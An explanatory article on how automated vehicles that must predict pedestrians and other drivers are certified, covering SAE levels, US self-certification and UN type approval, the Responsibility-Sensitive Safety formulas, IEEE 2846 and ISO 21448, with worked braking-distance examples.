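# How regulators certify automated vehicles that must predict people, and what this offers for AI agents

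## Why an automated vehicle has to predict people, and who approves it

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task, at least under stated conditions. It monitors the road, steers, brakes, accelerates and signals. Robotaxis are the best-known vehicles with an ADS. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, was making more than a million passenger trips a month in California by September 2025, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for legislators. In April 2026 the state also began to allow driverless heavy trucks.

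Automated vehicles share the road with people, and they are safe only if they predict roughly what those people will do. Whoever approves such a vehicle therefore needs evidence of how it handles human behavior, which is much harder to test than a brake or a seat belt. The same difficulty arises with AI agents, which are AI models that take actions on someone's behalf over several steps and often deal with other people.

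Engineers and regulators classify driving automation on a scale from SAE International, a standards body. The Congressional Research Service describes the levels in *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026). At Level 0 a person drives, perhaps with warnings or momentary emergency braking. Level 1 adds sustained help such as adaptive cruise control. Level 2 combines such functions, but the driver must still supervise. At Level 3 the system drives by itself in limited conditions, such as a traffic jam, and the person in the seat must take over when those conditions end. Level 4 systems, which include robotaxis, need no such person within their conditions. A Level 5 system would drive anywhere, but nobody has deployed one. The term automated driving system (ADS) covers Levels 3 to 5.

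The "conditions" in these definitions make up the operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other circumstances the makers designed the system for. Draft United Nations rules from early 2026 would have makers describe the domain's other road users as well as its geography, road types and lighting, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A maker who sets the domain is already making a claim about which people the vehicle will meet, since pedestrians are common downtown but rare on freeways.

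### Sensing, prediction and planning

A conventional ADS cycles through sensing, prediction and planning many times a second. In the sensing stage, cameras, radar and, in many designs, lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) feed software that finds the objects around the vehicle, labels them as pedestrians, cyclists, trucks and so on, and tracks each one's position and speed. Prediction uses those tracks to estimate where each object will go over the next several seconds. For a pedestrian at the curb, the output is usually a few possible paths, each with a probability, such as 95% for waiting and 5% for crossing. Planning then picks a path and speed that make progress and obey traffic law while keeping the risk of a collision low given all the predicted movements.

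After a near miss, an engineer can inspect such a system and find the stage that went wrong. The sensors may have missed the pedestrian, or the forecast may have underestimated the chance that a detected pedestrian would cross.

Newer designs train one neural network to turn sensor data directly into a driving path. The network still has to anticipate people, because the driving in its training data is full of anticipation, but the prediction happens inside its internal calculations and there may be no separate forecast to inspect. Some developers add an output that shows a forecast next to the chosen path. This helps, but it doesn't prove that the path depended on the forecast.

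*What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem et al., 2025), a position paper from TU Braunschweig and several German companies, explains why engineers find large networks hard to vouch for. The largest have up to trillions of interacting parameters, too many for a person to follow, and a slight change in the input can change the output a great deal. But the paper also argues that AI gets too much of the blame. Developers cannot foresee every situation a vehicle will meet on open roads, and long interactions between road users are unpredictable whatever kind of software drives the vehicle.

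I think that is right, in the sense that a hand-written rule about pedestrians can be just as wrong about pedestrians.

A regulator who could read every forecast would still need to know whether people behave as forecast. With a single network, the regulator has no separate forecast to examine when people behave differently.

### Why the car cannot brake for everyone

Take a car at 13.4 m/s (30 mph) that needs 0.5 s to respond and then brakes at 7 m/s², which is a hard stop on a dry road. Its stopping distance is the distance it covers while responding plus the distance it covers while braking:

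13.4 × 0.5 + 13.4² ÷ (2 × 7) = 6.7 + 12.8 ≈ 19.5 m

The whole stop takes about 2.4 s. A pedestrian who starts 1.5 m from the car's path and walks toward it at an ordinary pace of 1.4 m/s enters it in about 1.1 s.

Suppose the car is 15 m away when the pedestrian sets off. Even if it responds at once, it reaches the pedestrian after about 1.3 s, still moving at 8 m/s. To stop in time, it would have had to start responding about a third of a second before the pedestrian took a step. With better brakes or sensors it could start later, but if the pedestrian is close enough, it still has to respond before the step, which it can do only by predicting it.

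The alternative to prediction is to assume that every pedestrian will step out. To be sure of stopping within 1.1 s, the car would have to pass this pedestrian at no more than 4 m/s, or about 9 mph. If the pedestrian stands only 0.7 m from the path, the response time alone uses up the half second available, so no speed is low enough. On a busy street, somebody is that close nearly all the time. A car that braked for everyone who might step out would hardly move and would hold up the traffic behind it.

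Needless braking is also dangerous. The California State Assembly briefing cites a study in which rear-end collisions made up 58% of the automated-vehicle crashes that companies reported to the state from 2018 to 2022. That figure doesn't show that the automated vehicles braked without cause. But the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, investigated the robotaxi company Cruise over inappropriate hard braking and closed the case in August 2024 after a software recall. California now requires companies testing automated vehicles to report sharp braking on faster roads, along with the type of object that triggered it. The threshold is a deceleration of 5 m/s², which is gentler than the stop in the example.

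An automated vehicle that passes a pedestrian at normal speed is relying on a prediction that the person will stay put, but its own movement affects what the person does. A pedestrian who sees the car slow down may decide to cross, and will more likely wait if it holds its speed. A driver in the next lane may open or close a gap depending on how firmly the car edges over. The planner therefore needs a separate forecast of what people will do for each action the car might take.

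A system that forecasts what other drivers will do before planning its own move can miss how they would react to it. In a dense merge, it may find no gap and wait indefinitely because its forecast doesn't account for drivers making room. Counting on others to yield is a worse error, because the vehicle will sometimes push in front of drivers who haven't seen it.

People also adapt to automated vehicles over months, and traffic data collected earlier cannot include the new behavior. In 2023, for example, activists immobilized robotaxis by placing traffic cones on their hoods.

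### Four models of people

A safety argument makes assumptions about several groups, including other road users, who are not all predictable in the same way. A model that predicts commuting adults very well can still be wrong about children outside a school. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a proposal for guidance on the UN rules, would distinguish people who knowingly use the road and understand its rules from children and animals, who may not respond to rules or signals. Makers would have to address both groups.

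A design may also depend on a person to take over or help. At Level 3 this is the person in the driver's seat. For a robotaxi it may be a remote assistant, who advises the vehicle from elsewhere but does not drive it. The safety argument assumes that this person will notice a problem, understand it and act in time. The Congressional Research Service lists studies of Level 2 and Level 3 cars that found drivers were less vigilant, supervised poorly and relied too much on the technology. Sometimes a design also depends on people who never agreed to help. Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, complained in July 2026 about vehicles that get in the way of emergency crews. "They're not bringing extra people to drive the vehicle off," Morrison said in Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

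The reference driver is a model of a competent human driver against which an authority judges an automated driving system (ADS). *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that the UN rules require an ADS to match or exceed such a driver. How good the driver is depends on who builds the model. Draft guidance on GlobalAutoRegs would have makers explain how they apply the idea and would treat no single approach as better than the rest, so two makers could measure their systems against rather different drivers.

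Virtual tests use simulated road users, which are software pedestrians and drivers. If the simulated pedestrians step back whenever a car comes near, a dangerous car will pass the test. When a company builds its simulated pedestrians and its prediction software from the same data, both can contain the same mistake about people, and the test will not reveal it. The UN rules require virtual testing tools to meet credibility criteria, partly because of problems like these.

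### Who approves the vehicle, and what "certify" means

Standards bodies such as SAE, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and UL Standards & Engagement write voluntary standards. They cannot approve a vehicle for the road or keep it off. When a company certifies to one of these standards, it declares, or pays an assessor to declare, that its product or process conforms. The standards can still matter in law because, as Nolte and colleagues point out, developers are typically expected under product-compliance laws to keep up with the state of the art, which standards help define.

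US federal law relies on self-certification, in which the manufacturer certifies the vehicle and the government does not approve it before sale. The United States Code's *Certification of compliance* (2020) requires the manufacturer to certify at delivery that the vehicle complies with the applicable federal safety standards. The manufacturer may not issue the certificate if, taking reasonable care, it would have reason to know that the certificate was false. The standards cover things like brake hoses, mirrors, seat belts and airbags. None of them yet sets requirements for how an automated driving system drives, so a robotaxi's federal certificate does not cover how it handles pedestrians.

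NHTSA acts afterwards. It can investigate, and can require a recall if it finds a breach of a standard or a defect that poses an unreasonable risk. It also requires companies to report certain crashes. Between June 2025 and July 2026, its follow-up on those reports contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls, according to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). Those totals cover driver-assistance systems as well as ADS.

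NHTSA can exempt up to 2,500 vehicles a year per manufacturer from standards they cannot meet, for instance because they have no brake pedal. In July 2026 it cleared the robotaxi company Zoox for commercial deployment under such an exemption (Holland & Knight, 2026). The agency can now attach operating terms to an exemption and revise them as the system develops. These terms are probably the closest the federal scheme comes to approving driving behavior in advance.

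It may soon go further. In March 2026 NHTSA began work on performance requirements for ADS, and Morrison wants tests of "behavioral competencies" that let a maker know for certain whether a vehicle passes. In its September 2026 press release, *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*, the U.S. Department of Transportation promises the first safety standards for automated-vehicle competency. The strategy is guidance and creates no binding duties, as Fischer (2026) notes in *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles*. Federal law also requires these standards to be objective, which will be awkward because a repeatable test needs a pedestrian who, unlike real pedestrians, does the same thing every time.

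States control driver licensing, traffic law and insurance, and 43 of them had passed laws on automated vehicles by February 2026. If a state sets a vehicle standard for an aspect of performance that a federal standard already covers, the two must be identical. Some states require permits. In California, a maker that wants to charge passengers must certify that its vehicles can obey the rules of the road. This certification covers the vehicle's behavior, which the federal one does not, but the maker makes both certifications itself. The state can enforce its requirement by restricting or withdrawing the permit.

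Under type approval, an authority must examine and certify a type of vehicle or system before anyone may sell it. The European Union uses this system, and its framework includes UN regulations under a 1958 agreement whose members recognize one another's approvals (European Commission, 2025). In June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum voted for two matching texts on automated driving. One is a global technical regulation, which the United States supported. Each signatory decides through its own national process whether to adopt it (NHTSA, *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation*, 2026). The other, UN Regulation No. 185, is for type-approval countries and cannot take effect before late January 2027 because members have six months to object (United Nations, 2026).

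The draft global text set general requirements, such as that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", and Sidley found no numerical performance thresholds in it. Makers must instead present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe for its stated use. Approval then means officials found the argument convincing, which is a broader finding than a pass in a brake test and depends more on judgment.

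In Britain, under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must authorize a vehicle, in addition to type approval, before it counts as self-driving. A named company must also answer for the way the vehicle drives.

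## Written assumptions about what other people will do

A maker can write down its assumptions about people as numbers, for instance that the car ahead will never brake harder than 8 m/s². It then designs the automated vehicle so that the vehicle cannot hit anyone who stays within those limits. Officials can examine the numbers and dispute them.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is the best-known scheme of this kind. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and automated-driving technology, set it out in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They began with the duty of care in tort law, under which people must take reasonable care not to harm others. No driver can allow for the worst that everyone else might do, so drivers assume a reasonable worst case. RSS puts this assumption into formulas built around five rules: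 don't hit the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on your right of way, take care where you can't see, and avoid any crash you can avoid without causing another.

### The following distance

The first rule sets a minimum gap between two cars in the same lane. The automated car is travelling at speed v behind a car travelling at speed u. The car ahead suddenly brakes at B, the hardest braking RSS assumes of it.

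The automated car needs a response time ρ before it brakes, and in that time it covers vρ. It may have been speeding up at the wrong moment, so the formula adds ½aρ², where a is its greatest acceleration. By the end of the response time it is moving at v + aρ. It then brakes at b or harder, and stops within (v + aρ)² ÷ 2b. Meanwhile the car ahead has rolled forward u² ÷ 2B before stopping, which leaves the automated car that much more room. The gap it needs is therefore

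d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² ÷ 2b − u² ÷ 2B

or zero if that comes out negative. Take both cars at 20 m/s (45 mph), a response time of 0.5 s, acceleration of up to 3 m/s² and braking of at least 4 m/s², with a car ahead that can brake at 8 m/s²:

| Part of the formula | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Travel during the response, at the starting speed | 20 × 0.5 | 10.0 m |
| Extra travel from speeding up | ½ × 3 × 0.5² | 0.4 m |
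| Braking from 21.5 m/s | 21.5² ÷ (2 × 4) | 57.8 m |
| Less the stopping distance of the car ahead | 20² ÷ (2 × 8) | −25.0 m |
| Gap needed | | about 43 m |

If the car ahead can brake at only 6 m/s², it travels 33 m before stopping and the gap shrinks to about 35 m. Changing only the assumption about that car's braking shortens the gap by 8 m, or nearly two car lengths.

The developer's own braking figure matters even more. Raising it from 4 to 7 m/s² would cut the 43 m gap to about 18 m. But the developer can test its own car's brakes, not those of the car in front. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues write that if the leader brakes harder than B, the proof no longer holds and there might be an accident. Setting B very high protects against that, but in the limit the car has to treat every moving vehicle ahead as stationary, which in the example would require a gap of 68 m. They conclude that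 regulators should set the values, because these determine what any driver, human or robotic, may assume about others.

Under RSS, a situation is dangerous when the gap falls below d, and the car must then make a "proper response". During the response time, it may move in any way within its acceleration limit. After that, it must brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again. To prove that this prevents a collision, it is enough to check the gap at the start and once both cars have stopped, because the gap is smallest at one of those two moments as long as b is smaller than B. Induction extends the proof to the whole drive, since each dangerous period ends with a safe gap or a stationary car. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a machine-checked version of the proof, made with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion.

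The proof applies only if its premises are true, and some of them are about what other people will do. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) describes a contract in which each vehicle must obey the rules and may plan assuming that everyone else does too.

RSS uses similar reasoning for two cars side by side. It assumes that both drift toward each other during the response time and then correct, and it requires that some space remain between them. When many cars are nearby, the vehicle calculates the response required for each one separately and follows the strictest.

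The same method applies to pedestrians, with smaller numbers. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider someone standing on a residential road who might accelerate at 2 m/s² for half a second and then slow at the same rate. That person moves 50 cm in all, so the car must be able to stay outside a 50 cm circle around them. The pedestrian in the previous section stood 1.5 m from the car's path, so the car may drive past at normal speed. The car doesn't have to brake for everyone because RSS assumes that a pedestrian who starts to move will notice the car within half a second and stop, which may not be true of someone looking at a phone.

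### A standard with blanks in it

In April 2022, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that also writes standards, published IEEE 2846, which adopts the idea of written assumptions but not the RSS formulas. The standard concerns "safety-related models", which are any representations of safe driving, such as RSS, that rest on assumptions about others.

In its overview of the final draft, IEEE (2022) defines reasonably foreseeable behavior as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". The standard then works through seven common situations:

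- following another road user
- driving next to one
- driving between one ahead and one behind
- meeting a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user who is crossing
- meeting someone who is coming the other way
- negotiating an intersection where everyone is visible
- negotiating an intersection where something blocks the view

It sorts other road users into pedestrians, cyclists, other vulnerable road users, and vehicles, whether a person or an ADS drives them.

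For each situation and kind of road user, the working group asked which movements could bring that person closer to the automated vehicle. A developer must bound these quantities, which include speed, acceleration and braking (both along the road and across it), heading, how fast the heading changes, how far someone wanders within a lane, and response time. When the automated vehicle is following someone, only that person's hardest braking matters. When it is driving next to a cyclist, the relevant quantities include sideways speed and acceleration.

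Under the standard, a developer assumes a maximum braking rate for the car ahead, but the standard doesn't specify that rate. It also sets no pass mark for any situation. The working group nevertheless promoted it as the only standard to provide "a framework for acceptable risk", which seems generous because the numbers come from somewhere else.

In early 2022, regulators had supplied very few of these assumptions. The working group found two precedents. Germany's rules let a developer assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s², which would give a gap of 48 m in the example above. The UN regulation on automated lane keeping classifies the system's own braking above 5 m/s² as an emergency maneuver.

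The research literature didn't settle what pedestrian speed to assume. The working group's review of 30 documents found average walking speeds at crossings of 1.5 to 1.9 m/s, a top speed of 4.6 m/s among jaywalkers in one source, and 12.4 m/s for running jaywalkers in others. The last figure is about as fast as the best sprinters have ever run. A pedestrian 10 m from the road needs more than five seconds to reach it at 1.8 m/s but only 0.8 s at 12.4 m/s, which would force the car to drive very slowly past anyone in sight. Both speeds are technically possible, and the definition requires a credible or measurable rate of occurrence. A regulator would most like to see a decision on how low that rate can be, which the definition doesn't specify.

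The standard also leaves out errors in perception and prediction, so a conforming car can still fail to see a cyclist. IEEE states in the standard's scope that it does not guarantee the safety of the overall system. *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (2026) points out that two conforming vehicles may also not be safe with each other. For example, if one company assumes that the car ahead will brake at no more than 6 m/s² and another builds a car that brakes at 8 m/s², the first company's car will follow the second's at 35 m when it may need 43 m.

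People on the street act on what they expect of an automated vehicle. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the standard covers what other people may do but not what they may reasonably expect of the vehicle.

### Choosing and checking the values

IEEE has since published two additions to the standard. The first, IEEE 3321, is a recommended practice for choosing the values the standard leaves open. As IEEE (2025) describes it, a developer first works out which of the standard's assumptions apply, given the type of situation, the road and the people nearby. The developer then picks reasonably foreseeable values for that context and updates them as the scene changes. For example, the limits assumed for a person walking along the sidewalk may need to change if that person turns toward the curb. Finally, the developer runs the safety-related model with those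 values and checks its output against performance objectives.

If a car brakes too often, its developer may lower the assumed speed of pedestrians until the car drives acceptably. This is sensible engineering, but the assumed speed then reflects both how pedestrians move and the ride the company wanted. A regulator would need to see the traffic data behind it as well as the test results.

The second addition is an amendment, 2846a-2025, which covers lane changes and more kinds of road user. The plan in IEEE (2023) was for it to also cover merging lanes and explain how to build complicated situations from the simple ones. The group had hoped to finish both documents in early 2024, but the recommended practice came out in April 2025 and the amendment in May 2026.

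Neither document puts a public authority in charge of the values. According to IEEE (2026), the working group had eight voting members in May 2026, all of them companies, including Waymo, Zoox, Nvidia and Uber. Regulators such as the U.S. Department of Transportation attended occasionally as observers. The companies know the subject best, but they also have the most to gain from assumptions that let their vehicles drive briskly.

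### Taking the numbers from traffic

Values could also come from observing people. Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023), in *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, tried this with a public dataset of drone video from a university campus in Aachen, Germany, where the speed limit is 50 km/h. The dataset covers almost three hours of weekday traffic, with 1,124 vehicles and 7,101 pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users. They knew of no earlier attempt to extract the standard's assumptions from real data.

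Their program treated each car in turn as if it were the automated vehicle. It searched the recording for four situations adapted from IEEE 2846, measured how the other people moved, and took the most extreme value it found as the bound. They left out response time, which the recordings could not supply. Some of the results for two of the situations were:

| Road user | Hardest braking when ahead of the car | Cases | Top speed along the direction of travel when crossing | Cases |
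|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 0.95 m/s² | 3 | 8.24 m/s | 1,464 |
| Cyclist | 2.46 m/s² | 132 | 13.13 m/s | 173 |
| Motorcyclist | 1.94 m/s² | 17 | not applicable | |
| Vehicle | 2.01 m/s² | 328 | not applicable | |

Certad and colleagues warn that three pedestrians are too few to be representative. The figure for vehicles is based on more cases but is more worrying. Across 328 cases, no driver ahead braked harder than about 2 m/s², which is gentle. Ordinary cars can brake several times harder, and drivers do so when a child runs into the road, but the drone's three hours of footage included no such braking.

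If a developer put 2.01 m/s² into the RSS formula at the campus speed limit, with the other values as before, the required gap would be zero. This is partly because of a flaw in the original formula that Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) had already identified in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*. The formula compares only where the two cars come to rest, but a follower that brakes harder than the leader can hit it before they stop, even if the follower's calculated stopping point is farther back. Their corrected version gives a gap of 2.2 m. But if the driver ahead braked at 8 m/s², the car would need about 25 m.

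Some of the extremes are wrong in the other direction. The pedestrians' greatest acceleration while crossing was 6.45 m/s², about twice the 3.09 m/s² that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues cite as an estimate for the sprinter Usain Bolt. This seems more likely to be a tracking error than a real acceleration. The gentlest braking by vehicles following the car was 0.0001 m/s², presumably because most of those drivers had no reason to slow down. That value is useless as an assumption about how the driver behind will respond in an emergency.

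The exercise is still useful because it produced numbers that other people can inspect, along with the number of cases behind each one, which a developer's private values don't offer. But the most extreme value in a recording depends heavily on how long the camera ran and how well the tracker worked. Setting a bound on rare behavior requires far more recorded traffic, deliberate attention to emergencies, and a stated rule for which behaviors are too rare to include.

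### When the limits fail, and when they are too wide

Koopman and colleagues worked directly with RSS, in a study funded by Mobileye's owner, Intel, where one of the three worked. They still found many ways for real conditions to fall outside the assumed bounds. Most cars can't brake harder than about 1 g (9.8 m/s²), but some can with better tires or brakes. The car ahead may hit a boulder and stop faster than any brakes could stop it. The follower's brakes may be wet or overheated. The car ahead may swerve away and reveal a much slower one that is already too close. Hasuo illustrates the general point with a comet hitting the car in front, a case where RSS offers no protection and nobody would blame the car behind.

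A car that always assumed the worst about everything would be safe but useless. With both cars at 25 m/s (56 mph), the calculated safe gap ranged from 1.4 m to 727 m, depending on how well each could brake. The longest gap is for a follower on ice behind a leader with excellent grip, and a car that assumed the worst would have to keep that gap even on a warm summer day.

RSS's supporters answer the charge of timidity by pointing out that agile driving was one of the model's original goals. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues set that goal, and *Vision Zero* (2019), a follow-up from the same team, repeats it. With moderate values, the supporters have a point. The 43 m gap in the worked example is 2.2 s of travel, close to the two-second rule of thumb for human drivers. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) adds that the values can vary from place to place, and that they set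 a "culturally sensitive balance between safety and usefulness". That description is fair, and it implies that the mathematics doesn't determine the balance.

Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the operational design domain into many small regions, each with its own limits and its own proof. Dry, flat highway would be one region and icy hills another. The car would switch between regions as conditions changed. If a ball rolled into the street, for example, the car would switch to a region where it drives very slowly, because a child may follow. The guarantee within each region is strict, so the remaining uncertainty is whether the car has picked the right region.

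They admit that this can look like moving the uncertainty elsewhere, but it does seem to help with weather and road surface, because a car can measure temperature and check a map. It helps less with people, because deciding that a child is likely to run into the road is a prediction, and the written limits were supposed to spare the regulator from judging predictions. *SafeCast* (2025), which describes a forecasting system for automated vehicles, goes further and infers RSS limits from the recorded movements of the road users in each scene instead of fixing them in advance. That should reduce needless caution, but the limits then depend on the behavior of whoever was recorded, much as they did in Aachen.

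### Not to blame

Even when its assumptions hold, RSS guarantees only that the automated vehicle will not cause a crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge at the outset that a vehicle can rule out being hit by others only by staying off the road. For example, a car in the middle lane of a busy highway cannot avoid a crash if the cars beside it steer into it.

One of their examples is harder to accept. A pedestrian waits at a crosswalk with a red light while an automated car approaches on green. The car may assume the pedestrian will stay put. If the pedestrian steps out while the car still has room, it must brake. If the pedestrian steps out later and the car hits them, the car is "not responsible". It can therefore approach at normal speed "without worrying about the pedestrian".

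This distinction is useful to courts and very attractive to manufacturers. Hasuo observes that uncertainty over liability is a heavy burden on companies that want to deploy automated vehicles, and that RSS would give them a clear boundary. A regulator responsible for road deaths has a different interest, because a pedestrian is just as badly hurt whoever is to blame. The draft UN requirement that a system's driving "shall not cause a collision" is ambiguous in the same way.

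The proponents reply that the fifth rule requires the car to look for an evasive maneuver when someone else fails to respond properly. The maneuver, such as braking or moving over, must avoid the crash without violating the car's duties to anyone else. To find one, the car assumes that the other party will keep accelerating or braking at their present rate. So once the written limits have failed, the car goes back to forecasting, with a much cruder forecast than those in ordinary prediction software. If it finds no such maneuver, it has met its obligations even though the collision happens.

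The rule also applies only once the situation is dangerous. Many human drivers would have slowed down earlier, when they saw a teenager at the curb looking the wrong way. RSS allows this but doesn't require it, so a developer could prove full compliance for a car that never slows down early.

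## Hazard analysis and safety cases under ISO 21448 and UL 4600

A car can misjudge a pedestrian and hit them even when every part works as designed. ISO 26262, the main safety standard for car electronics, doesn't cover this. It deals with faults such as a failed chip or a software bug, and it assumes that a function is safe as long as it does what its designers intended. That assumption is reasonable for an airbag controller, but not for a system that has to predict what people will do.

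ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), better known as ISO 21448, covers harm that occurs without a fault, a subject engineers call SOTIF. Its central term is "functional insufficiency", a gap in specification or performance that can cause such harm. The standard applies to driving automation from Level 1 to Level 5 and replaced a preliminary version from 2019. The British catalog entry, BSI's *Road vehicles. Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), lists it as current but under review.

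ISO 21448 is mostly a method for finding such gaps and reducing the risk from them. UL 4600, an American standard, covers the argument that the finished vehicle is safe. A developer can use both.

### A pedestrian who turns back

Suppose an automated car is driving at 8 m/s (18 mph) on a two-way street. A pedestrian ahead crosses its lane, sees an oncoming van that isn't slowing, and hesitates 1 m beyond the 2 m wide strip of road the car will pass over. After a second, the pedestrian turns and walks back at 1.4 m/s.

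| Time since the pedestrian stopped | Pedestrian | Car, if it holds its speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Stops 1 m past the car's path | 20 m away |
| 1.0 s | Turns and starts back | 12 m away |
| 1.4 s | Still outside the path | 8.6 m away, the last point from which it can stop |
| 1.7 s | Steps into the path | 6.3 m away |
| 2.5 s | In the middle of the path | Reaches the pedestrian |

The 8.6 m assumes a response time of 0.5 s and braking at 7 m/s², as in the earlier stopping example. A car that responds only when the pedestrian steps back into its path hits them at 5.7 m/s, or about 13 mph. If the car had begun braking gently, at 2 m/s², half a second after the pedestrian stopped, and then braked hard at the same moment as before, it would have stopped with about 3.7 m to spare. The car can avoid the collision without predicting that the pedestrian will turn back, but it must treat the hesitation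 as a reason to slow down.

### From insufficiency to harm

In ISO 21448's causal model, an insufficiency leads to hazardous behavior only when it is activated by a triggering condition, which is a circumstance in the traffic scene. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023) explain in *STEAM & MoSAFE* that hazardous behavior causes harm only in certain conditions, such as when someone is in the way, and that the people involved may still avert the harm.

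In the example, the hazardous behavior is that the car holds its speed toward someone who may come back. Working backward, an analyst can find that the planner treated the lane as clear because the forecast assigned almost no probability to the pedestrian turning back, and that it did so because very few people in its training data turned back after clearing a lane. This is an insufficiency of performance. There may also be an insufficiency of specification if the car was required to yield until a pedestrian had left its path and nobody considered a person who has left it by one step.

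The triggering condition is therefore a pedestrian who has just left the car's path, stops close to it and turns back. The car's distance is not part of this condition because it affects only whether the wrong forecast does harm. The forecast is dangerous if the car is between about 6 m and about 14 m away when the pedestrian turns. If the car is closer, its front passes before the pedestrian is back in its path. If it is farther away, it can stop even after they step in.

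This derivation was easy because the example started from the answer. In practice, an analyst has to think of the pedestrian first. ISO 21448 suggests methods for this, such as studying the requirements, the operational design domain, the dependencies between functions, and field experience. It also has a separate list for planning algorithms. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) applies some of these methods to a single trajectory planner. But no mature method yet exists for identifying triggering conditions systematically, according to Wan's master's thesis at the Technical University of Munich, *Developing a Tool-Assisted Approach for Triggering Condition Analysis with ISO 21448 Compliance* (2025), so the result depends a good deal on who does the analysis.

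### What counts as a wrong prediction

ISO 21448 divides a driving system into sensing, planning and acting. Its table of contents has no heading for prediction, so an analyst has to cover forecasts mostly under planning. They fit awkwardly because engineers normally define an error as the difference between a computed value and the true one. When a detector reports a pedestrian, the pedestrian either is or isn't there, but Czarnecki and Kuwajima point out that a forecast has no such ground truth. It should reflect the range of possible futures, and it is wrong if it leaves out a likely one.

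If the forecast gave this pedestrian a 3% chance of turning back, and they turned back, the forecast may still have been good. The developer can only check it against a large number of similar encounters. If the forecast gives each of 100 hesitating pedestrians a 3% chance of turning back and 12 do, it is wrong about hesitating pedestrians. The developer therefore needs recordings of many people hesitating, but most people cross a road without hesitating.

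Czarnecki and Kuwajima argue that a momentary error is rarely dangerous, and that analysts should look for dangerous patterns of errors over time. In the example, the car can still stop if its forecast misses the turn and shows the lane as clear for up to 0.4 s, but not if the error lasts longer. Engineers can measure how often the forecast stays wrong for more than 0.4 s, which makes this a much more useful requirement than "predict pedestrians accurately".

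### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 sorts the scenarios a vehicle may meet into four areas. The numbering below follows *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025), but the examples are new.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: a pedestrian crosses without pausing | Area 2: a pedestrian turns back, and the developer knows the car handles it badly |
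| **Unknown** | Area 4: an odd scene nobody thought of, which the car handles well | Area 3: a pedestrian turns back, and nobody has thought of it |

The developer tries to shrink Areas 2 and 3. Analysis, test driving and simulation can move a scenario from Area 3 to Area 2. The developer then changes the software or restricts where the car may drive, and tests again until the scenario belongs in Area 1. ASAM, a standards body for vehicle development and testing, describes the goal in *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* as proof that the vehicle behaves safely in known scenarios, plus a sufficiently low likelihood of meeting unknown unsafe ones. Area 3 is the difficult part because nobody can list what is in it or show that it is empty.

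Early in the process, the developer rates each hazard for severity, exposure (how often the situation arises) and controllability (whether the people involved could avert the harm). It then sets an acceptance criterion, the level of risk it will treat as reasonable. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) explains that this criterion may be a number, such as a maximum rate of incidents per hour, or a qualitative statement, and that what counts as unreasonable depends on the organization's appetite for risk. ISO 21448 therefore requires the developer to set a criterion but does not specify what it should be.

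A validation target is the amount of testing needed to show that the system meets the criterion, in hours or representative miles, as *Contributing Factors to Consider While Defining Acceptance Criteria and Validation Targets* (2022) explains. Suppose the developer will accept one collision with a returning pedestrian in 10 million hours, and expects its cars to meet the dangerous version of the encounter once in 1,000 hours. The car may then fail in one such encounter out of 10,000. To be 95% confident of that from testing alone, the developer needs n encounters without a failure, where

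(1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ = 0.05

which makes n about 30,000. At one encounter per 1,000 hours, that is 30 million hours of driving, for one hazard. Developers therefore stage such encounters on tracks and in simulation. They can reach 30,000 quickly that way, but the result then depends on whether the staged pedestrians hesitate as real ones do.

The standard is not very clear about how to do this arithmetic. In *Towards a Quantitative SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, published a year after the standard, Putze (2023) asked how ISO 21448 "require[s] or suggest[s]" a quantitative validation and proposed adjustments to the standard's risk terms.

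Once the changes and tests are done, the developer evaluates the residual risk against the criterion and recommends for or against release. A clause added in the 2022 edition requires the developer to watch for new problems in service, evaluate them and feed them back into the analysis. At this stage, the developer should find out if pedestrians have started turning back more often because they distrust driverless cars.

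### People outside the car

ISO 21448 also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse. Its two examples involve people inside the car: a driver who stops paying attention while a Level 2 system is on, and a driver who thinks the system is on when it is off.

Okada, who works for the automated-driving company TIER IV, and Gallina argue in *Safety of the Intended Functionality of External Human Interfaces* that this reflects a wider neglect. The standard defines misuse as using the system in a way its maker did not intend, and a pedestrian doesn't use the system. They also find nothing in the clauses on design and triggering conditions that requires a developer to analyze how the vehicle and other road users respond to each other.

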